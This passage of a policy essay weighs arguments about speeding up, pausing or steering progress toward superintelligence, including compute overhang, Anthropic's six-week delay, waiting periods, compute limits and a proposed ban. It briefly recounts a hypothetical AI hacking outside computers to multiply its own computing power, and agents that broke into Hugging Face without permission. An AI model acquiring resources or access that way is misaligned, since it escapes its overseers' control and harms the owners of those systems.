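Yudkowsky described one form in *Hard Takeoff*. A computer chip in 2008 could perform about two billion steps a second, one after another, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second. Chips were 20 million times as fast, but nobody knew how to make them think. He argued that if somebody discovered how, the speed of serious thought on Earth might jump.

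GovAI estimates how large a similar jump could be today. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). In one set of tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If an AI as good as an expert researcher needed no more computing power than current models, these existing chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. GovAI puts the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million.

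The AI research workforce probably wouldn't appear all at once, since AI is taking over research one task at a time. The AI researchers' experiments would also need many of the same chips that run the researchers themselves. But the more chips there are when AI gains the last important research skills, the larger the jump in the workforce would be.

A pause in training could add to the overhang. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If companies stopped training larger models for two years but kept buying chips at the rate needed to continue this trend, they could then train a model with about 20 times as much computing power as the last one. They would have skipped the intermediate model due after the first year, so nobody would have had a chance to study its faults. GPT-4 used between 100,000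 and a million times as much computing as GPT-2, if more efficient algorithms count as extra computing. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold jump is about a quarter of that increase.

The size of the jump depends on what else stops during the pause. Companies buy chips they expect to use, so a long ban on larger models might also reduce chip production. But they could still want more chips to run the models they already have. Software research might also continue, in which case each chip could do more at the end of the pause than at the start.

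*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines the view that reaching powerful AI soon, through a slow and continuous takeoff, would be safest. Its authors found the case stronger than they had expected. An early start and a slow takeoff might go together partly because developers who start while chips are scarce have less spare computing power, or overhang, to draw on. But starting early also means starting with less safety research.

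An AI might also suddenly increase its own computing power. Yudkowsky imagined one that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It breaks into poorly protected computers across the internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes its research only ten times as fast, the planned improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and each one can then speed up the next. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for private information, not processors, but they had already completed the first step of this scenario by getting into another organisation's computers without permission.

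## What the claim implies for speeding up, slowing down or steering

People who agree that superintelligence will come anyway disagree about what to do. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize want to speed it up. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, also thinks that people can't prevent superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but it wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Others would try to change which technologies come first, not when superintelligence arrives. Believing that it will come isn't enough to justify any of these policies, because each also depends on what a few years are worth and what people could do with them.

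### Hurrying

Mechanize's founders argue that a delay prevents nothing and means more people will die before automation can produce cures. They also hope automation will end chronic pain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feels the same urgency, but he argues for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

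The argument for hurrying assumes that hurrying won't make the outcome worse. Mechanize's essay compares the benefits of automation with the loss of human work, but leaves out the possibility that advanced AI might kill people or escape human control.

Even for someone who cares only about people now alive, a rough calculation suggests that a small reduction in risk could justify delaying superintelligence by a year. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise saves everyone alive when it arrives. A year's delay then loses 48 million lives on average, because the 60 million people who die that year would have had an 80 percent chance of being saved. But each percentage point by which the delay reduces the risk saves about 80 million lives, so the delay saves lives on balance if it reduces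 the risk by more than about 0.6 points.

That threshold is higher than the one in the earlier hazard example, which left out deaths from ordinary causes. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research reduces the risk by one percentage point, which would still exceed the threshold. If a year of research reduced the risk by only half a point, hurrying would save more of the people now alive.

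### Waiting

Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with a loss from delay much larger than Mechanize's. The supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo about 10¹⁴ human lives, which seems to be an overwhelming reason to speed up.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can change when humanity settles them by perhaps a few decades. If the stars will be usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of the total. Adding one percentage point to the chance that humanity ever reaches them gains about as much.

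This reasoning supports a delay only if the delay makes a good outcome more likely, because waiting is otherwise a pure loss. The reasoning also assumes that people who don't yet exist matter as much as those who do. Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters more if only existing people count, since they may die before the benefits arrive.

His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes up that narrower question and favors speed much more than the earlier paper did. It concludes that, under many assumptions, people now alive should accept even a high risk of catastrophe, because they would otherwise die of old age. The best plan is often to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. The difference reflects a change of question more than a retraction, because the later paper sets aside the future generations that dominated the earlier one.

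A late pause also makes sense if researchers can learn more from advanced models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a year of delay is more useful shortly before superintelligence than long before it. But nobody knows exactly when superintelligence will arrive, so people who wait until the last moment to pause may act too late.

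### Changing the order

*Differential technological development*, a policy that Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. It is compatible with the belief that people will eventually develop every important technology, because the order in which technologies arrive can still matter. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles in many countries, which would be much less dangerous if an effective missile shield had come first.

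Suppose AI that can design a deadly virus is five years away and a reliable defence is seven years away, so the world is exposed for two years. If all technology advances at half the speed, the AI arrives in year ten and the defence in year fourteen, so the exposure lasts four years. If all technology advances twice as fast, the exposure lasts one year. Changing the overall pace never makes the defence arrive first, but bringing the defence forward by two years, or delaying the AI by two years, removes the exposure.

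In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply this idea to AI itself. They want people to speed up AI applications that improve judgement, help rivals reach and verify agreements, or counter particular dangers, for instance by automating alignment research. Developers could prepare the data and computing power for these tools now, so that the tools work as soon as the underlying models are good enough.

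The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could sort technologies this way. Nielsen quotes his view that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs", because helpful techniques are so closely related to dangerous ones. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the software's owner and anyone trying to break into it. Nielsen adds that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult, so successful alignment could protect people from the AI itself while making it more useful to those who want to do harm. A defence that can be misused can still be worth having early. Software companies can use a flaw-finding AI to repair their products before they sell that AI to everyone.

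The policy fails completely against a weapon that no defence can stop. Nielsen thinks the only protection from such a weapon may be to suppress the research that leads to it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced a small slowdown on 30 November 2026 (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

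The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) published an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figure is so small because Anthropic's researchers, and the AI systems that assist them, can keep improving algorithms, data and the later stages of training during the delay. When the run begins in January, it can use those six weeks of improvements. The main loss is that the new model starts helping with research six weeks late. If it would make research 5 percent faster than the current model does, for example, the delay loses 5 percent of 42 days, or about two days of progress.

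The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of stronger measures too:

| Measure | Event postponed | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
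| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Limit capabilities research to 15 percent of computing power | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

The two to three days are therefore weak evidence that the date is fixed. They show that delaying one input does little while the other inputs keep growing. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a measure slows AI only if it reduces the computing power or labour that goes into development, or makes developers use them less efficiently. Lifland and colleagues write that the project's own forecast that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 assumes nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

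The estimate also doesn't measure whether the six weeks make the next model safer. If the delay prevents the theft of the model's weights or reveals a flaw in its goals, it could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it. Someone who worries about the people waiting for cures should also see little harm in such a delay.

However, Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in the race between companies, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, it has given up about half its lead to postpone the danger by days. A delay by one company can therefore affect who builds superintelligence much more than when it arrives.

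This is why Amodei won't stop alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, treats the choice as a bet. If a company puts the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent when it moves quickly and 60 percent when a rival does, then by its own estimate dropping out makes a good outcome less likely.

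But every company can think this about itself. Suppose three companies each believe it, and all estimate that the chance would be 90 percent if they slowed down together. Each prefers the joint slowdown to winning the race, but none will slow down first.

### Rules for every developer

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

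According to GovAI, Chan and colleagues recommend in their September paper that governments develop ways to limit how fast capabilities grow, monitor high-stakes experiments, and shut them down if necessary. They also want governments to be able to agree internationally on a slower pace without fear of falling behind, and to develop the tools for checking such agreements in advance.

Amodei proposes that after training a much more capable model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He calls this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

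Such a rule could change the kind of growth as well as its timing. If AI did all the research, a fixed wait would set a minimum time for each generation. That would rule out a mathematical singularity, though growth could still be extremely fast.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Even the longer delay falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through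 thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85, and says the driver needs to stop.

Larsen and Dean would instead limit the computing power that companies use for research to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. Their proposal would cut the research share to 15 percent, and the company could use the rest for customers and safety research. They think the year gained by this limit would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

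Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested that developers agree not to push *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this would miss advances made outside pretraining. Anthropic's delay has the same weakness.

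Almost any such rule needs inspectors who know what a company's chips are doing. Otherwise, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could obey the rule on the chips it reports and break it on others. Under the project's proposal, companies would log every job, classify it by purpose and let an independent auditor check the totals. Deciding what counts as capabilities research is the difficult part, since an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

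Rules in one country leave foreign rivals free to continue, but those rivals may slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Parrack adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage would last through a pause and become more useful as AI took over research, unless export controls on chips failed.

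This makes a slowdown of some months look tolerable for the United States, but not one of many years. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and probably require an agreement with China, whereas Amodei expects that the risk would be very small without a pause if developers and governments made the right choices.

The proposal that goes furthest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and in November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Democrats take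 control of both chambers in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive to AI legislation.

### Which claim each policy has to defeat

Most of these policies can succeed even if the claims about arrival and final capability are true:

| Policy | Arrival on every path | Same final capability | Same goals and rulers |
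|---|---|---|---|
| One company delays a model to make it safer | Can be true | Can be true | Must be false |
| Speed limits and verified agreements | Can be true | Can be true | Must be false |
| Protective technologies first | Can be true | Can be true | Must be false |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Must be false | Must be false | Can be true |

A speed limit requires only that people can change when advanced AI arrives. A verified agreement also requires rivals to hold back while it lasts, whereas determinists assume that a rival will always go ahead. Building protective technologies first requires that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, but Mechanize claims that the order is roughly the same whatever people choose. All three policies aim to improve the outcome, which they could not do if every path ended with the same goals in force and the same people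 or machines in control.

A permanent ban can succeed only if the claim about arrival is false, and that claim has the strongest support of the three. The American bill could not prevent arrival permanently on its own, since it would bind only one country. It could still work as a pause, in which case it would need no more than the other agreements do.

The ban is also the only one of these policies that would help in the long run if every superintelligence were certain to destroy humanity. Better training or a more careful company in the lead would make no difference. A ten-year delay would still give most of the eight billion people now alive ten more years of life.
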